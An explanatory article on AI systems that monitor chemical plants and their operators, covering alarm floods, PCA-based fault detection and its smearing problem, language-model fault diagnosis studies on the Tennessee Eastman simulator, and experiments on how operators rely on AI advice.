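# AI monitoring of industrial plants and their operators: safety and ethical questions

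## What does AI monitor in an industrial plant, and what is left to the operators?

Chemical plants, refineries, power stations and many factories run largely on automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and computers adjust valves and pumps in response. A few operators in a control room monitor the plant and take over when the automation can no longer control it.

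Companies are now adding artificial intelligence to this arrangement. Some systems learn patterns from years of plant data and warn of trouble early. Others use language models to suggest what an operator should do, and the newest take corrective action themselves. Some systems analyse people, using site cameras or records of what operators look at and click on. Because these plants hold flammable or toxic material under pressure, a wrong output can contribute to an accident. The software also changes operators' work and sometimes affects their privacy.

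### One reactor, from a small upset to a shutdown

The division of labour between AI and operators is easy to follow in the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant. Researchers have used it since the 1990s as a common test for monitoring and control methods. Gases react in a reactor, and the output passes through a condenser, a separator and a stripper (a column that removes leftover reactants from the product). A compressor sends unreacted gas back to the start. The model has 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can change, and without any control it drifts out of its safe range.

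In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) subjected this plant to a disturbance in which one reactant arrived in the wrong proportion and the reactor pressure started to climb.

Regulatory control is the layer that responds immediately. Its automatic loops hold temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at set values, called setpoints. In a pressure loop, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with the setpoint, and a valve moves slightly to reduce the difference. In Alhazmi's simulation, the controllers repeat this every 36 seconds. The loop works as long as the valve has room to move and moving it can offset the problem. Venting gas relieves pressure but does not correct the mixture coming in, and once the valve is fully open, the loop can do nothing more to reduce the pressure.

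At 2.9 hours into the run, the pressure crossed a threshold and set off an alarm. Engineers set alarm thresholds some way inside the danger limits so that an operator has time to respond. The alarm indicates a symptom (high reactor pressure), but the operator has to work out the cause and the remedy. Acknowledging the alarm does not change the process. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which language-model agents run a chemical process, states this explicitly for its simulated plant with 22 alarms.

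Nobody responded in Alhazmi's run, because it was meant to test basic control alone. The pressure rose for about three more hours. At roughly the sixth hour it reached 3,000 kilopascals, about thirty times atmospheric pressure, and triggered an automatic protective shutdown, called a trip. In a real plant, a safety instrumented system carries out the shutdown with its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controls does not also disable it.

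The simulation stops there, but a real pressure vessel normally also has a relief valve. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside overcomes it and gas escapes, often to a flare. The valve needs no software or electricity. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the usual diagram of these defences from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. The diagram starts with the design of the process and moves outward through basic control, alarms and operator supervision, the safety instrumented system and mechanical protection to emergency response in the plant and the surrounding community. Each is a protection layer, a safeguard meant to stop an accident even if the others fail.

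The trip in this example was avoidable. Alhazmi had deliberately switched off two more advanced controls that engineers had already designed for the plant. With them on, the plant kept running for the full 48 hours of the test despite the same disturbance. When a plant trips, it loses production and must restart, and process-safety incidents concentrate in start-ups and shutdowns. Operators therefore have good reason to fix a problem before the safety system trips the plant, but this sometimes leads them to keep it running too long.

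### The operator's work, quiet and otherwise

When a plant is running normally, control loops make most of the valve adjustments and the operator mostly checks. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), written largely by researchers at the automation company ABB, describes plants with several hundred signals spread over many screens and calls constant observation of so much data mentally challenging. The operator pages through these displays, compares readings with what is normal for the day's production, and makes sure that the product meets its specification.

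Operators' work changes in an abnormal situation, a departure from normal running that regulatory control cannot correct and that someone must diagnose and handle. Kotriwala and colleagues point out that plants are highly automated during steady production but give operators very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets, when help would matter most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general pattern four decades ago, in which designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people.

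A laboratory experiment illustrates what "handling" an alarm involves. In *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023), volunteers ran a simulated reactor and distillation column with eleven process variables. When a variable left its range, a beep sounded and its label turned from black to red. The volunteer had to find the variable in the alarm list, open a graph of its recent history, work out the likely cause, pick a valve and move it. Skilled participants first moved the valve slightly to see how strongly the process reacted, then waited before correcting. If the disturbance lasted longer than two minutes, the simulated plant shut down automatically.

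The time available runs from two minutes in that exercise to about three hours in the Tennessee Eastman run, and an alarm is only useful if it comes early enough for the operator to do the task. Every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Safety engineers may count a person's response to a designated alarm as a safeguard in its own right, under the conditions set out in HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

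### Why alarm floods defeat people

All of this assumes that operators face one alarm, or a few. On 24 July 1994 an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, after a lightning strike had upset the process. Operators had been receiving alarms for five hours. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that the alarms came at least every two or three seconds, and that two operators received 275 of them in the last eleven minutes. Somebody had to notice, acknowledge and act on each one. Meanwhile liquid was collecting in a knock-out vessel, a drum that takes liquid out of gas, and several operators missed it. The vessel overfilled and the explosion followed.

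An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Besides the flood at Milford Haven, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, screens with no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. These failings made the flood worse, because an operator without an overview has only the alarm list to go on, and one of the readings behind that list was false.

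Alarm floods happen because the parts of a plant are connected. A blocked line lowers the flow downstream, which changes a temperature and then the pressure in the next vessel, with an alarm at every step. As *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) explains, the alarms tend to follow the path along which the fault spreads, so their order gives a clue to its origin. Software can use that clue, but a person who gets a new alarm every few seconds mostly cannot, and is likely to treat each alarm as a separate problem when one repair would clear them all. The regulatory loops may already be at their limits by then, so adjusting them one at a time achieves little.

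In the control room, AI can warn operators before a flood of alarms begins, or identify the likely cause once it has begun. But a warning that arrives during the flood adds to the messages operators have to read.

### What the software watches, and what it may do

Today's systems take their data from the equipment, the process, people on the site, or the operator in the control room. Some only detect that something is wrong, while others also explain the likely cause, advise on a response, or act. Kotriwala and colleagues expected in 2021 that in most cases machine learning would not trigger actions directly and a person would still make the decision. That is still true of most announced deployments, but no longer all.

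**Equipment.** Predictive maintenance uses vibration and process readings to forecast when a pump or compressor will fail, so that a crew can repair it at a convenient time. According to an article by the American refiners' trade association in BIC Magazine, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Phillips 66, LyondellBasell and BASF all have such programmes. Planners decide how to act on the forecasts. Because the forecasts look days or weeks ahead, planners usually have time to recheck a mistaken one, whereas control-room advice does not allow that time.

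The best-documented AI product for monitoring the industrial process is the Experion Operations Assistant, made by the control-system company Honeywell. It combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of problems before they happen. At its commercial launch in March 2026, Honeywell (2026) said that Chevron and TotalEnergies were among the companies that had piloted it, and that its warnings came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell (2025) had earlier reported that at the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead on a delayed coking unit, which breaks heavy oil residue into lighter products.

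Ten minutes' warning is useful to a control-room operator. But the figures are Honeywell's own, and the company did not report in either announcement how often the assistant gave false alarms or how many events it missed. Operators could rely on its warnings much less if five correct forecasts came with five hundred false ones rather than five.

In a related project, Chevron and Honeywell announced in 2024 that they would build an alarm-guidance system. According to Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes*, the software searches past records for patterns of alarms and for the operator actions that brought the process back to normal. Its advice should be strongest for upsets that a site has often seen. It has little to draw on for a fault that nobody there has met, which is when an operator most needs help.

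The companies seldom offer explanation as a separate product. They promote forecasts and advice, and include any explanation with those.

Honeywell has also moved beyond monitoring to systems that act. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the petrochemical company Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations at its Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi. In June Honeywell introduced the platform behind it, Experion Cognition, whose software agents make some decisions for the operator. Honeywell (2026) expects the platform to widen each operator's "scope of responsibilities" and to let less experienced staff run a plant with something like a veteran's knowledge. The June announcement does not specify which setpoints the agents may change or when a person must approve their actions. Research has gone further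 in simulation, where Alhazmi's language model handled abnormal situations on the Tennessee Eastman plant without an operator.

ExxonMobil applies computer vision to live camera footage in its refineries and alerts staff to potential hazards "or behaviors", according to a BIC Magazine article. Including behaviors means that the system monitors workers as well as equipment. For example, footage that shows a leak can also show which worker stood too close to it.

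Monitoring of control-room operators is still mainly a research subject. Balaji and colleagues tracked the gaze of ten participants over 110 tasks, using a camera that records infrared light reflected from the eye, and compared the results with a software model of an operator. They knew of very few studies that followed operators' performance in real time. An employer could begin without an eye tracker, because control systems already log each alarm and acknowledgement. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether such records, including response times and the number of alarms, can help predict whether an operator will respond correctly. Earlier work that it cites estimated workload from how operators moved between screens and entered values, and from their speech.

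### How common it is

Good figures on AI use in control rooms are scarce, and the largest recent survey covers safety departments. For *The Safety Shift* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, which sells software for such departments, and the non-profit National Safety Council surveyed 1,053 people in the United States online in February and March 2026. Most were managers responsible for environment, health and safety. 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots or exploration, and 2% none. A later breakdown, Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026), reports the highest adoption in energy and chemicals, oil and gas, manufacturing and information technology.

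These numbers are easy to overinterpret because the uses that respondents rated highly include risk assessment, data analysis and compliance reporting. A manager whose AI tool summarises incident reports therefore counts as a user, as does a refinery with forecasting software in its control room. A narrower survey of 300 process-safety professionals worldwide gives a much lower figure. Sphera's *2025 Process Safety Report* (2025), also published by a vendor, found that 24% were already applying AI in their safety programmes and 42% were using it or planning to. Some of the gap may be a year's growth, but a good part of it is probably because the surveys asked different people different questions.

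Managers in the 2026 survey most often worried about overreliance on AI in place of human judgment (51%), followed by data privacy and security (50%), while 30% named job losses or loss of skill. Each worry raises a question that evidence can at least partly answer. Do operators notice when the software's advice is wrong, and do they follow it when it is right? Can people who seldom diagnose faults still do so when the software fails? How much may an employer learn about an operator from gaze, clicks and response times? Engineers must also decide which safeguards should prevent a wrong output from moving a valve, and courts and regulators must decide who is responsible for an accident if those safeguards fail.

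## How does a monitoring system detect a fault and explain it?

An ordinary alarm compares one reading with one limit and ignores how readings relate to each other, although a plant's pipes and vessels link them closely. A temperature can be well within its limits and still be impossible given the flow and pressure beside it. Fault detection and diagnosis software, which detects that the process has departed from normal and then finds the cause, is based on these relationships.

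### Learning how sensors move together

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which condenses many related measurements into a few patterns that describe how they vary together. Chemical engineers began using it in the 1990s, and it is still the first stage of the *OperAItor* framework.

PCA learns patterns from a period of normal operation. The software rescales each sensor's readings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that 0 means average and 4 means four standard deviations above average. From the rescaled table X, with n rows of readings, it computes the covariance matrix S = XᵀX/(n − 1), which records how strongly each pair of sensors moves together. The eigenvectors of S are the patterns. Each is a list of weights, or loadings, one per sensor, and its eigenvalue gives how much variation the pattern accounts for. Engineers keep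 the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and treat the rest as noise. In OperAItor, 23 patterns account for 95.6% of the variation in 42 signals.

If the readings of two thermometers on the same vessel have a correlation of 0.95, the dominant pattern is that both rise or fall together. This pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.95 and a loading of (0.707, 0.707), which weights the two sensors equally. The remaining pattern, in which one reading rises while the other falls, has an eigenvalue of only 0.05.

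When a new reading x arrives, the software computes its score, t = Pᵀx, where the columns of P are the loadings that the engineers kept. It then rebuilds the reading from the score alone, as PPᵀx. Two statistics come out of this:

- T² = tᵀΛ⁻¹t, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the kept eigenvalues. This measures how far the plant has moved along its normal patterns, compared with how far it usually moves.
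- SPE = ‖x − PPᵀx‖², the squared prediction error. This measures how badly the reading breaks those patterns.

For the two thermometers, with limits that 1% of normal readings would exceed, the statistics behave like this:

| Reading | What it looks like | T² (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | Both very high, in agreement | 16.4 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | Each within its usual range, in disagreement | 0 | 4.5 |
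| (4, 0) | One very high, the other average | 4.1 | 8 |

The middle row best shows why the method is useful. Neither thermometer reading is unusual by itself, so separate alarms on each would not go off, yet SPE is more than thirteen times its limit. The top row is harder to interpret because it may reflect either an upset or a higher production rate that was missing from the training data. OperAItor's training data included runs at 70% and 85% of normal throughput to avoid false alarms from changes in production rate.

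The inputs also included the outputs of the eight control loops, because a loop can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the cooling water arrives too warm, the loop opens the cooling valve further and the reactor temperature returns to its setpoint, leaving only the valve position abnormal.

Lower limits detect faults sooner but cause more false alarms. OperAItor's monitor takes a reading every half minute, so a limit that 1% of normal readings exceed would cause about one false alarm an hour on each statistic if the readings were independent. The monitor therefore waits for three readings in a row above a limit before raising an alarm. The developers also raised the T² limit from 42.1, the value given by the textbook formula, to 67.9 because ordinary disturbances in the training data pushed T² above 42.1. As a result, a fault has to grow larger before T² exceeds the limit.

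### When the scores point to a healthy sensor

T² and SPE show that something is wrong, but not where. To find out where, the software splits the statistic into one contribution score per sensor. For SPE, a sensor's contribution is the squared difference between its reading and its rebuilt value. Operators or engineers see the scores as a bar chart and start with the tallest bar. This relies on the assumption, stated in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Cartocci, Costante and colleagues, 2022), that the sensor with the largest contribution is the most probable culprit.

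The assumption fails in the last row of the table. Suppose the vessel is at its average temperature, thermometer 2 is working, and thermometer 1 has failed and reads 4.

1. The score is 0.707 × 4 + 0.707 × 0 = 2.83.
2. The rebuilt reading is 2.83 × (0.707, 0.707) = (2, 2).
3. The residual is (4, 0) − (2, 2) = (2, −2).
4. The contributions are 2² = 4 for thermometer 1 and (−2)² = 4 for thermometer 2.

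Suppose two thermometers should agree, but a failed one reads 4 while the healthy one reads 0. The model contains only the information that the two should agree, so it estimates both values as 2, the agreeing pair closest to the readings. Each thermometer differs from its estimate by 2, so both appear equally faulty, though one works perfectly. Engineers call this effect smearing, because the failed thermometer has raised the expected value for the healthy one.

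A better formula solves this problem only in part. A refinement called reconstruction-based contribution measures how much the SPE would fall if the software corrected one sensor and left the others alone. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* shows that the traditional scores can fail even when a single sensor is wrong by a large amount, and that the refined scores guarantee a correct diagnosis in that case. But the guarantee, as Cartocci and colleagues write it out, is only that the faulty sensor scores at least as high as any other. The two thermometers still tie, with refined scores of 8 each.

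No formula could break that tie, because the reading (4, 0) would be the same if the vessel had heated up and thermometer 2 had stuck at its average. With a third thermometer and a reading of (4, 0, 0), the plain SPE contributions are 7.1, 1.8 and 1.8. The failed sensor now stands out, although the two healthy ones still account for a third of the total.

Smearing also occurs in larger systems. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) describes a simulation with 15 variables in which only variable 7 was faulty. The refined scores identified it, but variables 1, 2, 6 and 10, which belong to the same related group, also scored high. *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation* compares three general ways of computing contributions, including the refined one, and finds smearing in all of them. In a real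 plant, an engineer must also distinguish smearing from the physical spread of the fault, since a blocked line actually disturbs the vessels after it.

Waiting for more readings before declaring a fault also reduces false alarms, but it delays detection. Cartocci and colleagues monitored 18 sensors on a small aircraft and kept a running tally for each. At each reading, the sensor with the highest score gained 0.01 and every other sensor lost 0.005, and the software declared a fault when a tally reached 0.2. The tally was very effective at reducing false alarms, but it takes at least 20 readings to reach 0.2. That is two seconds on the aircraft, where the sensors reported ten times a second. On a plant monitor that takes a reading every half minute, the same rule would need ten minutes, about as long as the warning time claimed for the best current products.

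### From scores to a written cause

Even when the list of sensors is correct, someone still has to diagnose the fault, for example by inferring a lost supply from lower feed flow, higher valve demand and lower pressures. A language model can attempt this diagnosis because it has some general knowledge of chemical engineering and can combine the list with a description of the plant.

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built for the Tennessee Eastman process. The system monitored 53 variables using PCA and reported a fault after six consecutive T² values above the limit. It then picked the six variables that contributed most to T² and calculated each one's percentage change from its normal average. It gave a language model these changes and a written description of the plant, and asked for the three most likely causes, with reasons. The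 researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now long out of date.

Each model ran under two conditions. In one, the prompt listed the 15 known causes and the model had to choose among them, as if every fault had occurred at the plant before. In the other, the prompt gave no list and the model had to propose causes itself, as it would with a new fault.

Four of the 15 faults never triggered the T² alarm, so the language models had nothing to explain. One of the four was a jump in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the faults that most methods recognise easily. FaultExplainer probably missed this fault because it does not compute SPE. When a cooling loop compensates for warm water, it changes the normal relation between valve and temperature, and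 SPE is designed to detect that kind of change.

Of the 11 faults that the system detected, GPT-4o found the cause of 7 and o1-preview of 9 when the prompt included the list. Without the list, each found 8, but these scores are not directly comparable because the researchers then accepted any cause related to the true one. The scoring was generous, because an answer counted if any of its three candidate causes was right, and some similar faults counted as the same. In the answers that Khan and colleagues published for the condition with the list, GPT-4o's top candidate was right for 4 of the 11 faults and o1-preview's for 5, with similar faults still counted as the same. GPT-4o also named the loss of reactant A as a candidate for all 11 faults, so its correct answer for that fault is weak evidence that it diagnosed the fault.

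A language model can add an inference that a bar chart does not contain. In Fault 7, a supply line lost pressure. The feed flow through it had fallen by 8.9% while the controller's demand for that feed had risen by 13.1%, and the pressures in three vessels were down by 3 to 4%. Both models concluded that the supply itself must have failed, because less feed was arriving even though the controller demanded more. A good operator would reason the same way from these numbers.

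The models failed when PCA selected the wrong six variables. In Fault 10, the temperature of a feed stream varied at random. The plant has no sensor for that temperature, and the six selected variables mostly related to a different feed and the steam supply to the stripper. The top answer from o1-preview was a slow decline in the chemical reaction, with a coherent account of how this would produce all six changes. GPT-4o's top answer was the loss of reactant A, although the flow of A had risen by 44%. It suggested that the control system might be compensating for a "perceived loss".

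Fault 13 was caused by a slow change in the reaction, which neither model proposed without the list. Both pointed to a shortage of reactant D. The explanation from o1-preview again accounted for all six changes, so in both cases it was complete but wrong. An explanation that covers every change is only as reliable as the selection of those changes, which PCA makes by arithmetic that is open to the errors described above.

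FaultExplainer's own contribution score adds another weakness. It multiplies by the sensor's current reading, so a sensor that reads exactly its average scores zero. For the two thermometers at (4, 0), the score would attribute the whole fault to thermometer 1. That would be correct if thermometer 1 were faulty, but the score would be the same if thermometer 1 were healthy and thermometer 2 had frozen at its average while the vessel heated up. The language model receives the result with no indication that the second case is possible.

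### What the newer systems add

FaultExplainer gave a language model a fixed summary and prompted it for an assessment. Most of the systems from 2025 and 2026 let the model call diagnostic software, look up facts about the plant, or report how certain the diagnosis is.

In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) use a language model that calls a neural network, trained on labelled Tennessee Eastman faults, to make the diagnosis. If the network gives its top fault a probability of at least 0.95, the language model reports that fault. Otherwise, the language model calls an ensemble of several copies of the network trained on different parts of the data, and reports the alternative diagnoses as well. On difficult faults, the single network was right 68% of the time and the ensemble 74%.

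One sample report ranks Fault 15 as the most likely cause, at about 30%, followed by Fault 21 at 29% and Fault 9 at 12%. It advises the operator to check for symptoms of the first two, but doesn't describe those symptoms. The true fault was one of the alternatives to Fault 15, so the ranked list was much more useful than a confident mistake. Another language model gave the report full marks for quality, but no operator took part in the grading.

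Liang and Sin compared ten language models on 100 cases, half of them chosen because they were uncertain. The best accuracy was about 0.83, counting half a point when a model named the true fault as an alternative. Even a model that always called its tools correctly could not do better, because it only relayed their output.

Letting the model also use its own judgment does not necessarily raise that ceiling. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, numerical summaries of 150 Tennessee Eastman runs covering five faults and normal operation. The specialist was a plain statistical classifier, which Kim deliberately chose to make enough mistakes for the models to have something to correct.

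| Who diagnosed | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the specialist's answer | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Always picking whichever of the two was right | 92.8% |

The specialist's answer helped the models a great deal, but the combination still did worse than the specialist alone, mostly because the models often stayed wrong when the specialist was right. This happened in 140 of the 295 cases where the model was wrong at first and the specialist was right. In the 99 cases where the model was right at first and the specialist was wrong, the model switched to the specialist's answer 15 times.

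The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own right answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which was as accurate alone as the specialist, accepted none of the specialist's corrections. Explicitly instructing the models to weigh the two sources did not help. The prompt had described the specialist's answer as a prior rather than physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it, so different wording might work better. Still, adding a language model to a validated classifier could easily make a plant's diagnoses worse, even if the explanations read better. Kim advises comparing the combination with the classifier alone before using it.

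Other systems add knowledge of the plant. OperAItor stores its simulated plant as a graph of 680 items and 1,157 relations, covering which pump feeds which vessel, which alarm belongs to which variable and which symptoms go with which fault. After a first ranking of possible faults, the software retrieves the parts of the graph next to the three leading candidates and to any active alarms. This fills a gap in FaultExplainer's inputs, because a stopped pump appears in the evidence even if PCA did not select a related sensor. However, the diagnosing model may only name faults from a catalogue, so it cannot identify a fault that nobody has entered there. According to Kim's survey, KDACL builds chains of cause and effect from process data and retrieved engineering knowledge, and AgentRCA compares possible faults using a model of the plant's normal behaviour. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), which diagnoses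 faults in machines, treats a classifier's output as a hypothesis and gathers further evidence with its tools before deciding.

Stated uncertainty is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that a system is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Hayat, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, trained a neural network on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process that takes the reliability of each sensor into account. It reached 93.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.037, against 0.040 for the same network without the reliability information. The gain is small, but an average gap of under four percentage points is good enough for an operator to take the probabilities at face value on that simulator.

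Calibration also matters in a system like Liang and Sin's, where a probability threshold of 0.95 determines whether the operator sees alternative diagnoses. An overconfident network would reach that threshold too often, and the operator would miss alternatives that should have been shown. New kinds of fault are harder to handle, because a classifier that divides 100% among the faults it knows will assign a new fault to some of them, perhaps with high confidence, unless its designers have provided a way to answer "unknown".

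### Plausible, faithful to the model, or true of the plant

People may call an explanation good because it is plausible, faithful or true, and it can have any one of these qualities without the others. A plausible explanation makes sense to someone who knows the process. A faithful one correctly describes how the model reached its output. A true one identifies what is actually wrong in the plant.

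The contribution scores that blame the two thermometers equally are fully faithful to the PCA model. *ABIGX* (2023) treats such scores as explanations of the model itself, and the model's error does consist of two equal parts. But the equal blame is false as a statement about the thermometers. The o1-preview account of Fault 10 was plausible but false. It also did not faithfully describe how the alarm was raised, because the language model had no part in raising it and was guessing at a cause from six numbers.

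Gravanis and colleagues tried to judge the explanations that two popular methods gave for a neural network's classification of Tennessee Eastman faults. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each sensor as the input moves from a baseline to the actual reading. SHAP, which is based on game theory, averages the effect of including each sensor across many combinations of the others. On Fault 11, a disturbance in the reactor's cooling water, both methods highlighted the reactor temperature, the cooling-water temperature and the cooling valve. On Fault 8, a varying feed composition, SHAP gave more weight to the compressor's power and the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients gave more weight to the reactor's cooling water and its valve.

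The two explanations of Fault 8 are for the same network, which was 99% accurate on both faults, so they cannot both completely describe how it decided. Gravanis and colleagues preferred SHAP's explanation, partly because the sensors it identified had moved further from normal. That makes it more plausible but does not establish which sensors the network relied on.

A natural test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model is to change the readings of the sensors it names and see whether the model's output changes. This is awkward with process data because, as Kotriwala and colleagues point out, SHAP and similar methods vary signals individually, which creates readings that the plant could never produce. For example, the flow might double while the valve position and pressure stay the same. It is unclear how far a network's response to impossible inputs reflects its response to real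 ones.

Only a check of the plant itself can show whether an explanation is true. A technician can compare thermometer 1 with a portable one and break the tie in a few minutes. Recovery is weaker evidence than it seems. Starting the standby pump can restore the flow regardless of what stopped the first pump, and the same cause may stop the second. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that AI agents carrying out scientific investigations could likewise restore a system's behaviour without identifying the underlying cause.

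The most useful part of OperAItor's diagnosis may be what the language model must list for each candidate fault: the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and checks that an operator could perform to tell the candidates apart. The developers describe the result as an inference, not a verified statement about the fault, but an operator can act on the list without first deciding whether to trust the model. Reading the list and performing the checks take time, though, and an operator in an abnormal situation may have only minutes to understand an explanation. In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured how long people need to do this.

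## Do operators decide better with AI advice, and when do they rely on it too much?

An operator deciding whether to act on an AI diagnosis can make two errors. Overreliance is accepting a wrong diagnosis, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. If researchers know which diagnoses were wrong, they can calculate an overreliance rate, the share of wrong diagnoses that operators accept, and an underreliance rate, the share of right diagnoses that they reject.

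Most studies report averages, such as the share of upsets that operators handle correctly or the time they take. Suppose an AI system advises on 100 upsets and gives the right advice on 90. Operator A follows the advice every time. Operator B rejects all 10 wrong recommendations, but also 10 of the right ones. For simplicity, assume that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the correct action and rejecting right advice never does.

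| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | 100% | 0% |
| Underreliance rate | 0% | 11% |
| Correct decisions per 100, AI right 90% of the time | 90 | 90 |
| Correct decisions per 100, AI right 60% of the time | 60 | 93 |
| Correct decisions per 100, AI always right | 100 | 89 |

Operators A and B have the same average at first, although A never catches an error and B catches all of them. B does much better once the AI becomes less reliable, as it may with a fault the plant has never had. A would rank first in an experiment where the advice is always right.

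### Four kinds of support in a simulated plant

One of the most detailed tests of AI advice in process control used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant by design. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe how they recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, and trained them for less than an hour. Each of the four groups had 23 people and a different kind of support:

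- Group 1 had alarms that all looked alike and procedures on paper.
- Group 2 had alarms coloured by priority and procedures on paper.
- Group 3 had coloured alarms and procedures on screen.
- Group 4 had everything that group 3 had, plus AI advice.

The AI in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links faults, readings and possible actions over time. The diagram identified the likely fault and a range of sensible settings, and a second program, which had learned by trial and error, chose a value within that range. For example, if nitrogen flow into the methanol tank was low while its control was on automatic, the diagram inferred that the control valve had failed. It recommended switching to manual and setting a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program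 suggested 5.6. The operator saw the fault and a short list of steps in a box on the screen, and could ignore them.

All participants faced three scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen by hand before the pressure fell too far. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The backup took two minutes to start, so the participant also had to slow the pump that was drawing methanol from the tank. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and nobody could repair it from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone into the plant, and then hold the reactor temperature down until the 18-minute test ended. This last scenario also produced an alarm flood.

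*Managing the unexpected* reports the results for the 87 participants with usable data. Because groups 3 and 4 differed only in the AI advice, comparing them isolates its effect:

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first correct step | Faster with AI | Faster with AI | No clear difference |
| Time to recover the tank pressure | Faster with AI | Faster with AI | Does not apply |
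| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No clear difference |
| Accuracy of the chosen setting | No clear difference | Better with AI | No clear difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No clear difference | Better with AI | No clear difference |
| Share of participants who failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

AI advice made people considerably faster in the first two scenarios and led to less serious outcomes in the second, but it did not clearly change how many people failed in any scenario. Failure meant that the tank pressure did not recover, the plant shut down or, in the third scenario, the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. In the first scenario, almost everyone succeeded with any kind of support, so the AI could do little to reduce failures. In the third, most people failed, and the only clear difference was that the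 AI group acknowledged more alarms.

Colouring the alarms by priority, which needs no AI, reduced failures in the third scenario in a comparison of group 2 with group 1 (p = 0.034, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100). This result needs repeating, because the researchers ran almost a hundred such tests, and about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The evidence for the gains in speed from the AI is much stronger, with p-values that round to zero.

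The researchers also fitted two statistical models to the logs and used them to estimate each group's chance of success in the third scenario. The models disagree about which support was best:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: uniform alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Group 2: coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Group 3: coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
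| Group 4: coloured alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 31% | 45% |

*Managing the unexpected* concludes from its first model, a Bayesian network, that coloured alarms with paper procedures worked best under the most difficult conditions. The second model, a regression, ranks the AI group first, probably because it treats the group as a number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient and so tends to estimate a steady rise or fall from group to group. The Bayesian network can give each group its own value, but with only about 21 people per group, a few individuals can shift that value a lot. The direct tests do not settle which group did best because they compare only neighbouring groups, and so never compare the AI group with group 2. The safest reading is that the AI advice had no demonstrated benefit in the alarm flood.

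### What participants did with the advice

The simulator logs record which valves people moved, but not whether they were following the AI. The researchers' observations provide some of that information. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that many participants in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once and stopped using the AI when the two seemed to conflict. Several people did not immediately notice that the system had made a suggestion.

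Most of this looks like underreliance, which may partly explain why the AI made so little difference when the task was hardest. Some participants also showed signs of overreliance, skipping crucial steps while using the AI and failing to solve the fault.

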